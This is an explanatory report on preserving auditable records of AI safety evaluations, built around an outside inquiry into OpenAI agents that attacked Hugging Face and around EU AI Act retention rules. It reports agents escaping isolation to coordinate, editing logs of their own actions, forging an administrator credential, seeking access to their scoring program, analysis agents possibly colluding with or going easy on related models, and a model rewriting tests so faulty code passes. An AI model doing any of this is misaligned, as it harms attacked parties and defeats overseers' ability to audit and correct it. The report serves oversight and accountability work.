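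In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents could reach some logs of their own actions and commonly edited them. The edits did not affect the transcripts that investigators later read, because a separate mechanism had recorded those. The keys that a developer uses to sign its logs also need to be kept separate from the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model used leftover signing-key material to create an administrator credential.

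A signed timestamp helps show when a log existed. The developer sends the latest hash, but not the transcripts, to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key. If the stamp predates the release, the developer can prove that it didn't write the notes after problems appeared. The developer could still get several versions of the log stamped and later produce the one it prefers, so the auditor should also ask the service for every stamp it issued to that developer.

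A regulator that holds only a hash of the log can detect changes but can't restore a lost log. If an outside body holds a full copy, an auditor can work without the developer's copy. Developers will worry about confidential material, and encryption can address part of that concern. But if the developer holds the only key, it can make the outside copy useless by losing the key. Splitting the key between the developer and a third party would prevent either from reading the copy alone, though both would have to be available when an auditor needs the copy.

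Attested hardware gives some assurance about which program wrote the log. A processor with a secure enclave, a sealed-off area for running programs, can sign a statement called an attestation that includes the hash of the program in the enclave. If the logging program runs there, an auditor can confirm that it was the version they inspected. But the operator still chooses what to send through that machine, so the log misses any run on other hardware. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice (English text published by the Future of Life Institute) already mentions attested hardware, though as a way to protect unreleased model weights while they are in use.

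### The inquiry at OpenAI

In the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, outsiders had to judge whether OpenAI's records were complete and unaltered. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The company meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

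They had two main sources:

- a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries broke down into more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, often many millions of tokens each

They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay the interviewers, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 at its normal prices. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

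They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. Anyone with the transcripts can still recheck what the agents did, but they cannot restart the model from chosen points, as Anthropic did with its own incidents.

The first batches of data were far from complete. By the end of the first visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate what was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found three. OpenAI later found six of the 15, then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

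If OpenAI had put those 285 transcripts in a hash chain, an auditor could have confirmed that every one was genuine and unaltered, but would still have had no record of about 70% of the activity.

After the second visit, the investigators listed this as a limitation in their draft. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had found these with a simple search for any ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the board. The investigators repeated their test, and an AI agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set. For 93, it also found the exact action that posted the message.

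They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone only narrowly supports it. With one miss in a sample of 100, a true share of missing messages as high as 4.7% can't be excluded at the usual 5% level. They estimated that the transcripts captured less of the activity, a little over 90%, because many lacked parts or ended early.

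This test worked because two systems had recorded the same events. A developer can set up a similar check. In the invented example, the model under test changed files in a code repository. An auditor could pick 100 of those changes at random and look for the transcript behind each one. If a transcript was missing, the auditor would notice even if nobody had ever entered it in the log.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, and the method was least reliable near the beginning and end of a transcript. A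 logging program that timestamped each action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

Some evidence was lost before the inquiry began. OpenAI says that on 6 July, during a security investigation that followed an outage, it switched to a fresh copy of the software the agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier board. At the time, it was dealing with a vulnerability that had given agents administrator access to that software. A recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code of Practice warns that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of it, so developers need to document it beforehand.

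The agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board materially but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent the board's latest hash to an outsider every hour, the investigators could have checked whether entries present on 13 July were later changed.

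### AI agents did most of the reading

If the average transcript was three million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a hundred working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed sub-agents of their own. These agents did the vast majority of the analysis behind the report's main results. In the terms used here, GPT-5.6 Sol was the analysing model, and the inquiry's report is partly an AI-generated safety analysis.

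METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, and the investigators say that in practice they had to defer to it substantially.

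The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because the other attackers had approved the act.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and made up about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators didn't catch any analysis agents lying, but they aren't confident they would have. They suggest that reading transcripts of agents colluding might have made the analysis agents more inclined to collude.

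METR and Redwood believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though no team could have read the material in the time available. The same is true of the hypothetical developer with 10,000 transcripts. But METR and Redwood published a long account of how the analysis could have gone wrong, and a developer defending a release has less reason to do that.

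### Rechecking the inquiry

A reader with only the published report can recheck some of its arithmetic. The investigators' categories of board entries add up to 1,200,597, exactly the total they give. Two other sets of figures don't match their totals. The results of the 100-message test add up to 101, probably because one message, posted by an automated script after its author's transcript had ended, appears in two rows. The investigators count about 63,000 messages that were not files, but their five categories of such messages add up to 70,677. Automated logs and coordination messages make up exactly 7,000 of these, so the lower figure may leave them out, but a reader can't be sure. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusions.

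To go beyond the arithmetic, an outsider would need records that the public doesn't have. The table lists them for four findings.

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and listed the relevant passages | The transcripts, the instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol and all of its lists |
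| Agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board | An AI agent searched for the authors of 100 random messages | The 100 messages, the agent's search notes and the copy of the board |
| Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that scored their tasks | AI agents labelled the motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully | The 100 transcripts with their raw chains of thought, and the labels |
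| The order of events | A script estimated the time of each action | The script, and the exact times if OpenAI can still retrieve them |

For the first finding, GPT-5.6 Sol had to list the entries that showed the behaviour and explain each one, so an outsider could check a sample of the 700 by reading the listed passages, which might take minutes per transcript. The roughly 600 others are much harder to check. A transcript that the model cleared has no listed passages, so someone would have to read all of it, and three million tokens take a person 150 hours. As in the invented example, the practical answer is to have a different model read a sample and let people check whatever it finds.

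Using a different model would also address the worry that GPT-5.6 Sol was too lenient toward models like itself. The transcripts contain attack methods and OpenAI's trade secrets, so OpenAI would probably refuse to send them to a competitor's model, but it could have an open model read them on its own machines.

To re-run the original analysis, an outsider would need the same models and every version of the instructions, which the investigators changed as they went along. They used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cybersecurity filters and, for some of the work, a version with even fewer restrictions. A re-run at the original scale would cost about $400,000, and because results vary between runs, a single repetition would not settle much.

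The investigators' own records have gaps. They list several searches they ran on their first visit and add "some other sweeps we no longer recall". For one late analysis, they did not have time to check what surrounding text the classifying model had received. In a few places, they say they could not confirm a detail because they were no longer on OpenAI's premises when they wrote the passage. This suggests that the working material stayed there and that the people who signed the report can't freely consult the evidence for it.

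None of this is surprising after six days of work under pressure. A record keeper could have prevented most of it by saving the analysis agents' full sessions on the last day, including every prompt and classification, along with the data the agents had read. For this inquiry, the record keeper would ideally be neither OpenAI nor METR, since an outsider may one day want to question either of them.

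### The dispute over the terms

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. The two sides negotiated wording to mark the cuts. At the start of the report, the investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the rest are paraphrased, and readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals.

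These terms are better than those of an earlier review. In 2025 METR examined how OpenAI had tested whether people could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for harmful purposes. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to send its text to OpenAI for review and approval (METR, 2025).

Critics were still unimpressed because the inquiry addressed only the seven questions the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and which data to hand over. Almost all of the transcripts came from a single week, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also decline to invite anyone next time. Some concluded that nobody should call the report independent. One thought the investigators should have pressed for the records of the earlier coordination and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI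 refused. Others answered that a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's word alone, and that OpenAI had widened access twice when the investigators found it inadequate.

Before the inquiry, METR set out what a thorough investigation needs, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, which could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, METR's investigators got the interviews and, by the third visit, nearly complete transcripts for one week. They could not run the main model, and questions about training were out of scope.

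In a footnote, the investigators reply to the charge about independence. They write that they knew a harsh inquiry might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims and think the inquiry sets a strong precedent.

The reply is candid, but it concedes part of the critics' case, because a reader can't tell which decisions OpenAI influenced. The investigators sent OpenAI several drafts between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned comments and cuts on most of them. If a third party held those drafts, a regulator could see what OpenAI asked for and what the investigators gave up.

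The critics' point about who chose the data is harder to answer, because the transcripts and the copy of the board used to test them both came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* isn't a separate check, since OpenAI writes that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. OpenAI itself hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

The best independent record belongs to the victim, Hugging Face, whose forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. An investigator with both records could check a sample of those actions against OpenAI's transcripts. Any action without a transcript would suggest a gap that OpenAI had not disclosed. Most safety analyses have no victim with its own logs, which is a reason to place copies of the records outside the company before anything goes wrong.

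### When the developer may not keep the record

OpenAI held everything itself, and the outsiders had to come to its offices. Under the Code of Practice, by contrast, signatories must give independent evaluators suitable access to a model but may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. Under this rule, which is in an appendix of the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, such storage undermines the integrity of the evaluation.

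A developer that could read the evaluators' questions could train its next model to answer them. It could also see which weaknesses they were looking for and prepare its defence before they had finished. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without adequate privacy for evaluators, it is hard to fully trust their independence or their results.

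But the rule leaves a gap in the developer's record. Suppose that outside evaluators in the invented example ran 2,000 tasks of their own and reported three minor cases of tampering, and the developer cited this to support its rating of "low". Eighteen months later the auditor asks to see the 2,000 transcripts, but the developer has only the evaluators' summary. If the evaluators have deleted the runs or gone out of business, the auditor can't recheck that part of the argument.

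Developers already work from summaries of others' findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which it then tried to reproduce. Anthropic's file would then contain the summaries and its own attempts to reproduce the findings, so an auditor could recheck those attempts but not the original findings.

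A developer that doesn't store these runs can't search them later. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching transcripts it had kept. If an agent breaks out during an evaluator's test, the evaluator may be the only one with the evidence and may not think to look for it.

The simplest solution is for the evaluators to keep the runs and send the developer or a regulator the latest hash from their chain. The recipient can't read the record from the hash but can use it later to check that the record hasn't been altered. However, if an entry can only be "flagged" or "cleared", the recipient can hash both words and see which one matches. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it, as long as they keep the strings.

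Evaluators could also encrypt the runs, keep the key, and let the developer store a copy. The Code requires express permission for this, but evaluators would give up little by granting it, since the developer could not read or analyse the runs. If the evaluators lost their own copy, they could recover the runs from the developer's, but only with the key, so a third party should hold a spare key.

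With either method, the evaluators' prompts pass through the developer's servers in readable form while the model is answering them, and the evaluators have to trust that nobody keeps a copy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluations that would protect evaluators as well as the developer's model. Attested hardware could let evaluators confirm that the server runs a program that stores nothing, if they can inspect that program.

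Evaluators would also have to keep the runs for as long as the developer must keep its own record, which would be hard for a small non-profit whose contract ended with the test. The contract can deal with this by stating how long the evaluators must keep the runs, who may open them and who takes them over if the organisation closes.

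## What EU law and the Code of Practice require developers to keep

The EU's AI Act sets some of the periods for which developers must keep their own records. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and for general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many different products. Frontier models fall under the second set. The rules for high-risk systems are more specific about logs, so they are easy to mistake for rules that cover all AI logs.

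### High-risk systems

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot when the system could become dangerous and monitor how it works in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

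Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

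In the invented example, doubts about the safety conclusion arose eighteen months after release. If these rules had applied, the developer could have deleted its operating logs a year before that, but would have had to keep its test logs for another eight and a half years.

After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate and to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rules for general-purpose models have no equivalent. Even Article 73 might not have protected the message board that OpenAI erased during its security investigation in July, because the article covers the AI system and doesn't mention the records around it.

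None of these rules applies yet. In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, the rules probably won't cover an analysing model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as employment, education and policing, but not judging the safety of other AI models.

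### General-purpose models

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation covering how it tested the model and what the evaluations found. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. For the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Article 55 requires providers of those models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and keep track of serious incidents.

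Neither article sets a retention period. The only one in this part of the Act is in Article 54, which requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Act sets no such period for providers based in the EU.

The duty to keep the documentation up to date can also make a later recheck harder. Suppose the developer in the example learns of the 20 wrongly cleared transcripts and corrects its description of the evaluation. Unless someone saved the old version, nobody can then see the description the developer relied on for the release.

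For frontier models, the Act requires only a detailed description of the evaluations and their results, which is also much less than the test logs that Annex IV requires for high-risk systems. From December 2027, for example, the maker of a tool that screens job applications will have to keep its signed test reports for ten years.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 allows it to request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any further information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, and the Commission can request access for the evaluation. The Commission can then require corrective measures, or have the provider restrict or recall the model. Fines under Article 101 can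 reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request or giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

In the invented example, the recheck could begin with a complaint from a software company that has built a coding tool on the released model and noticed the tampering. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that Article 89 allows such companies to complain to the AI Office, which can base an inquiry on a well-supported complaint. The AI Office could then request the 10,000 transcripts and the analysing model's notes. If the developer still has them, it would risk a fine by refusing. If it has deleted them, it can truthfully say so, and the AI Office would then have to show that some rule required the developer to keep them.

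The Commission used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported them on the 26th, with more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not published a list of recipients for the second group.

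Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether providers had to answer them. According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but a provider that ignores a request about a general-purpose model risks a fine.

The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins. It did so after judging the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Both companies had published unusually detailed accounts of their incidents. If even those accounts left the regulator with questions, a developer that keeps only what it published would probably have trouble answering them.

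### The Code of Practice

The more specific duties come from the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, which gives them more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A provider that has not signed must still comply with the Act, but it has not committed to the Code's retention periods.

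The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security for models with systemic risk. The most relevant to safety conclusions is the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office by the time it releases a model. The signatory must send the report uncut, except where national security law requires cuts, and must send updates within five business days. Because the AI Office holds its own copy, the developer cannot later rewrite the report unnoticed.

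Several parts of the Model Report bear on an AI-generated analysis:

- Measure 7.1(2) requires the developer to describe the model's past and expected uses, including any role in developing, overseeing or evaluating models.
- Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and an account of how the developer decided to proceed.
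- Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the risks, with descriptions of how the developer ran and scored the evaluations.
- Measure 7.3(1)(f) requires samples of the evaluations' inputs and outputs.

In the example, the analysing model scored the transcripts, so Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires the developer to describe that step. At least on a literal reading, the developer could comply with one sentence: "An internal AI model read all 10,000 transcripts, and staff reviewed the cases it flagged." The sentence is true, but an auditor could not tell from it which model read the transcripts or what instructions that model had.

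Measure 7.2 would be more useful to the auditor. Suppose the developer had written that the rating of "low" depended on tampering in fewer than one run in 500. Finding 32 cases in 10,000 runs, or one in about 310, eighteen months later would show that the condition had failed, without any argument about what "low" had meant. The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment, and it gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A developer that regularly relies on AI analyses can know their historical accuracy only if it has rechecked some of them.

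Measure 7.1(2), the only clause that explicitly mentions models evaluating other models, applies to the report on the model doing the evaluating. If the analysing model in the example is already on the market, its use in the analysis belongs in its own report, which the developer may have written before the analysis took place. The report on the newly released model would contain only the description of the scoring.

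### Updates and incidents

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include a serious incident, the failure of one of the stated conditions, and other reasons to think the assessment is materially inaccurate. The 20 wrongly cleared transcripts would probably qualify. For its most capable models, a signatory must provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Each update must include a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

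By comparing successive versions, the AI Office can see when a rating changed and what reason the developer gave. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low", for example, would be easy to follow. But the clause requires the developer to explain the change in the report, not to keep the evidence behind the earlier rating.

A correction can also affect other models. The Code allows a signatory to do less testing and reporting for a model if it is at least as safe as a "safe reference model" that has already passed a full assessment. If the developer in the example had used the released model as a reference and that model lost its status, the developer would have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped.

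Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep documentation of all the relevant information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or the date of the documentation, whichever is later. This information must include a root cause analysis, with the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. These inputs and outputs are closer to raw evidence than anything the Code requires for a routine evaluation.

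It isn't clear how much of an AI-generated incident analysis this covers. When Anthropic searched for further break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found four incidents. The transcripts of those incidents would clearly count as relevant information. The other transcripts support the conclusion that there were no more incidents of similar severity, so an auditor would want at least a list of them and Claude's verdicts. But a developer could reasonably argue that transcripts without an incident are not information about one.

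The five-year rule might never apply in the invented example. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents cover deaths, serious harm to health or property, major cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Rewriting a test so that faulty code passes is not one of these unless the code then causes such harm. If it did, the developer would have to keep the evidence it gathered for five years, but it could gather only what still existed after the first eighteen months.

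The reporting schedule does put some intermediate conclusions on file. After an initial report, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its incidents after about six weeks, so under this schedule the AI Office would have both that explanation and the later one on file, with their dates.

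### The ten-year rule

Measure 10.1 contains the Code's longest retention period. Signatories must draw up certain documentation, keep it up to date, and retain it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It consists of detailed descriptions of four things:

- the model's architecture
- how the model fits into AI systems
- the evaluations, including their results and strategies
- the safety mitigations

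The same measure also requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. Classifying 12 cases of tampering as "minor" is arguably a key decision. But this requirement has no retention period of its own, and it comes after the sentence that sets the ten-year period. One could read the ten years as covering the whole measure, since its title is "Additional documentation", but the order of the paragraphs suggests otherwise.

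Signatories may also leave this information scattered and compile it only when the AI Office requests it. This is sensible for decisions made by people, who leave emails and minutes and can answer questions. But if a model made the decision and the developer deleted the model's notes, the developer will have nothing to compile.

Measure 1.1 of the Transparency chapter requires signatories to document each model and to keep earlier versions of that documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Signatories therefore cannot overwrite old versions, which Article 53 does not forbid. However, the chapter's form mostly covers the model's size, design, training, energy use and similar matters, so an auditor would learn little from the old versions about a safety conclusion. xAI did not sign this chapter and has to comply with the Act's transparency rules in another way.

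### Reproducible evaluations

Appendix 3.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to conduct model evaluations with high scientific and technical rigour, which includes reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues define reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent model evaluation results" with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on the results.

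In this report's terms, this is re-running with a looser standard of success, because the results must be consistent but the text doesn't have to be identical. The definition doesn't specify how much results can differ and still count as consistent. In the invented example, whether 12 and 19 flagged transcripts are consistent depends on how much the total normally varies between runs of the same set-up, so a developer that never measured that variation can't tell.

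Under the Code, a developer can show that an evaluation is reproducible in any of several ways. It can have independent third parties reproduce or review the evaluation. It can securely give the AI Office adequate amounts of the data and code, with documentation of the methods and the computing environment. It can also use public interfaces, standards and tools. The Code gives these as examples, so other ways are possible.

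Giving the AI Office the material would serve a later recheck well, because "computing environment" plausibly covers most of the configuration, including the serving software and the hardware. The other routes may preserve much less, and the definition doesn't state how long a result must stay reproducible. If an outside laboratory reproduced the evaluation in the month before release, the developer would have shown that it was reproducible then. If the analysing model was available through a public interface, the evaluation was reproducible until the provider retired that model.

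The reproducibility requirement also applies only to evaluations. The count of 12 flagged transcripts is an evaluation result, and the label "minor" probably is too, because it is part of the scoring. The rating of "low" belongs to a later step, which the Code calls risk estimation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods for that step, but the reproducibility requirement doesn't cover it. If a developer asks a model to read all the evaluation results and write the overall judgment, that judgment may be the hardest part of the analysis to recheck, and it has the fewest rules.

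### Five transcripts out of 10,000

Measure 7.3(1)(f) of the Code requires developers to include in each Model Report at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also provide any trajectories (records of a model's actions in a test) that materially inform the understanding of a risk.

In the example, the AI Office would receive five random transcripts and probably the 12 flagged ones. The rule about informative trajectories doesn't help with the 20 wrongly cleared transcripts, since the developer didn't know they were informative.

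The five random samples are unlikely to help either. Each has a 0.2% chance (20 in 10,000) of being a wrongly cleared transcript, so the chance that at least one of the five is wrongly cleared is about 1%. Otherwise, the AI Office would read 12 cases of tampering that the developer had already reported and five transcripts that the analysing model had not wrongly cleared.

The AI Office can later ask for more, and the signatory must then provide a "sufficiently large" number of random samples. The Code doesn't specify the number, but we can work it out for this example. If the AI Office draws *n* of the 10,000 transcripts, each of the 20 has a 1 − *n*/10,000 probability of being left out, and the probability that the sample misses all 20 is roughly (1 − *n*/10,000)²⁰.

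| Random transcripts drawn | Chance of including at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 64% |
| 1,400 | 95% |

One missed case would show that the analysing model makes mistakes, but not how often. To estimate the share of wrongly cleared transcripts to within a tenth of a percentage point, the AI Office would need roughly 4,300 transcripts, close to half of the total.

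People could not read samples of this size. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the AI Office has around 125 staff, so reading 1,400 transcripts at ten hours each would take the whole office almost three weeks. In practice the AI Office would have to use its own analysing model and keep records of what that model did.

The result also depends on what counts as one evaluation. If the developer treats the 10,000 tasks as 20 evaluations of 500 tasks each, it has to provide 100 samples instead of five, and the chance of including a missed case rises from 1% to about 18%. The Code doesn't specify how finely to divide a large test, so two developers with the same 10,000 transcripts could provide very different numbers of samples.

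The developer also draws the samples itself, and nothing in the measure requires it to show that it didn't redraw them because it disliked the result. The simplest remedy is for the AI Office to choose the samples from a numbered list of every transcript, which the developer would need to have kept. The AI Office should also ask for the analysing model's verdict and notes on each sample, because the clause covers the inputs and outputs of the evaluation, and a developer might well take that to mean only what the model under test read and wrote.

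### Do these rules cover the analysing model's records?

The Code does not explicitly require developers to keep the records of an AI that analyses evaluations. Its general wording might cover them, but this is debatable and may vary by record.

Reproducibility is the first argument for a broad reading. If an AI grader decided which runs counted as tampering, nobody can obtain consistent results under the same conditions without the same grader, its instructions and the transcripts. The developer must also describe how it scored the evaluations and report all the relevant results, which plausibly include those of an earlier run that rated the risk higher. The AI Office can ask for more samples after it receives the report, which makes sense only if the developer still has them. The Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, also support this reading. They call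 for the measures to be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they recognise that information about serious incidents may disappear unless developers document it beforehand.

The ten-year rule can be read narrowly, as requiring developers to keep only a "detailed description" of the evaluations and not the raw material. The drafters could have required raw material here, as they did for the five samples, and even there they chose a small number. The paragraph on key decisions does not state a period. The recitals can also be cited for the narrow reading, since they provide that the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk. The developer in the example believed the risk to be low, so it could argue that a short description was enough. That argument is circular, because the records are needed to check the low rating that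 would justify keeping fewer of them.

The broad reading seems better for the transcripts and the grading instructions. A developer that deleted its transcripts a week after submitting the Model Report could not answer a follow-up request, and the clause on further samples would have no effect. This argument gives less guidance on how long the developer must keep these records. Ten years would be a natural choice, since Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep the description of the evaluation that long, but the Code doesn't explicitly apply that period to the transcripts or grading instructions.

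The arguments over whether developers must keep the analysing model's notes and chain of thought are more evenly balanced. The notes are the outputs of the scoring step, and without them an auditor can't tell why the model cleared the 14 transcripts with the false request. But by reproducibility the Code means re-running an evaluation, which doesn't require the old notes. A developer could therefore satisfy the definition with a working model and no notes, although, as the example showed, the notes are more useful for finding mistakes.

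The narrow reading is strongest for the weights of the analysing model. The Code's security rules apply to a model until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so its drafters evidently regarded deletion as normal. Developers have to keep a registry of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. The registry could help an auditor establish which models existed at the time of an analysis, but this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to preserve the weights.

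Signatories to the Code may not store outside evaluators' runs without permission, so they depend on the evaluators' records of those runs, which the Code doesn't require the evaluators to keep.

Enforcement began only in August 2026, and the topics the Commission has publicly named do not include AI graders or their records. Until the AI Office issues guidance or a court rules, a developer has to choose between the two readings. The broader one may take more storage and add some legal risk, but a developer that keeps too little can't correct that later.

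### An analysing model that never goes on sale

A developer may do its safety analysis with a model it never releases, such as a version trained to grade transcripts. The Act mainly regulates products that companies place on the market, so one could argue that it does not cover records of such a model.

This argument fails for most of the records that matter here. The duty to evaluate and document applies to the model under test, which the developer does release. If the scoring was part of that evaluation, the developer has to describe it, whether contractors or an unreleased AI model did the scoring.

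The argument is stronger for documentation about the analysing model, such as its training, capabilities and known weaknesses. An auditor would want to know, for instance, whether the developer had tested the analysing model for leniency toward related models. A signatory has to write a Model Report before it places a model on the market, so a model that stays in-house may never have one. The requirement in Measure 7.1(2) to describe the model's use in evaluating other models would then never apply, even though the Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory.

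The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. A recital also exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that can't release a model without a safety analysis would struggle to argue that the analysis is not essential to the product. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a small grading model has a better claim to exemption than a frontier model that grades transcripts.

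The break-ins of summer 2026 made it urgent to settle whether the Act applies during testing, because the models involved were still being tested. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to assess and mitigate risks runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The New Indian Express reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

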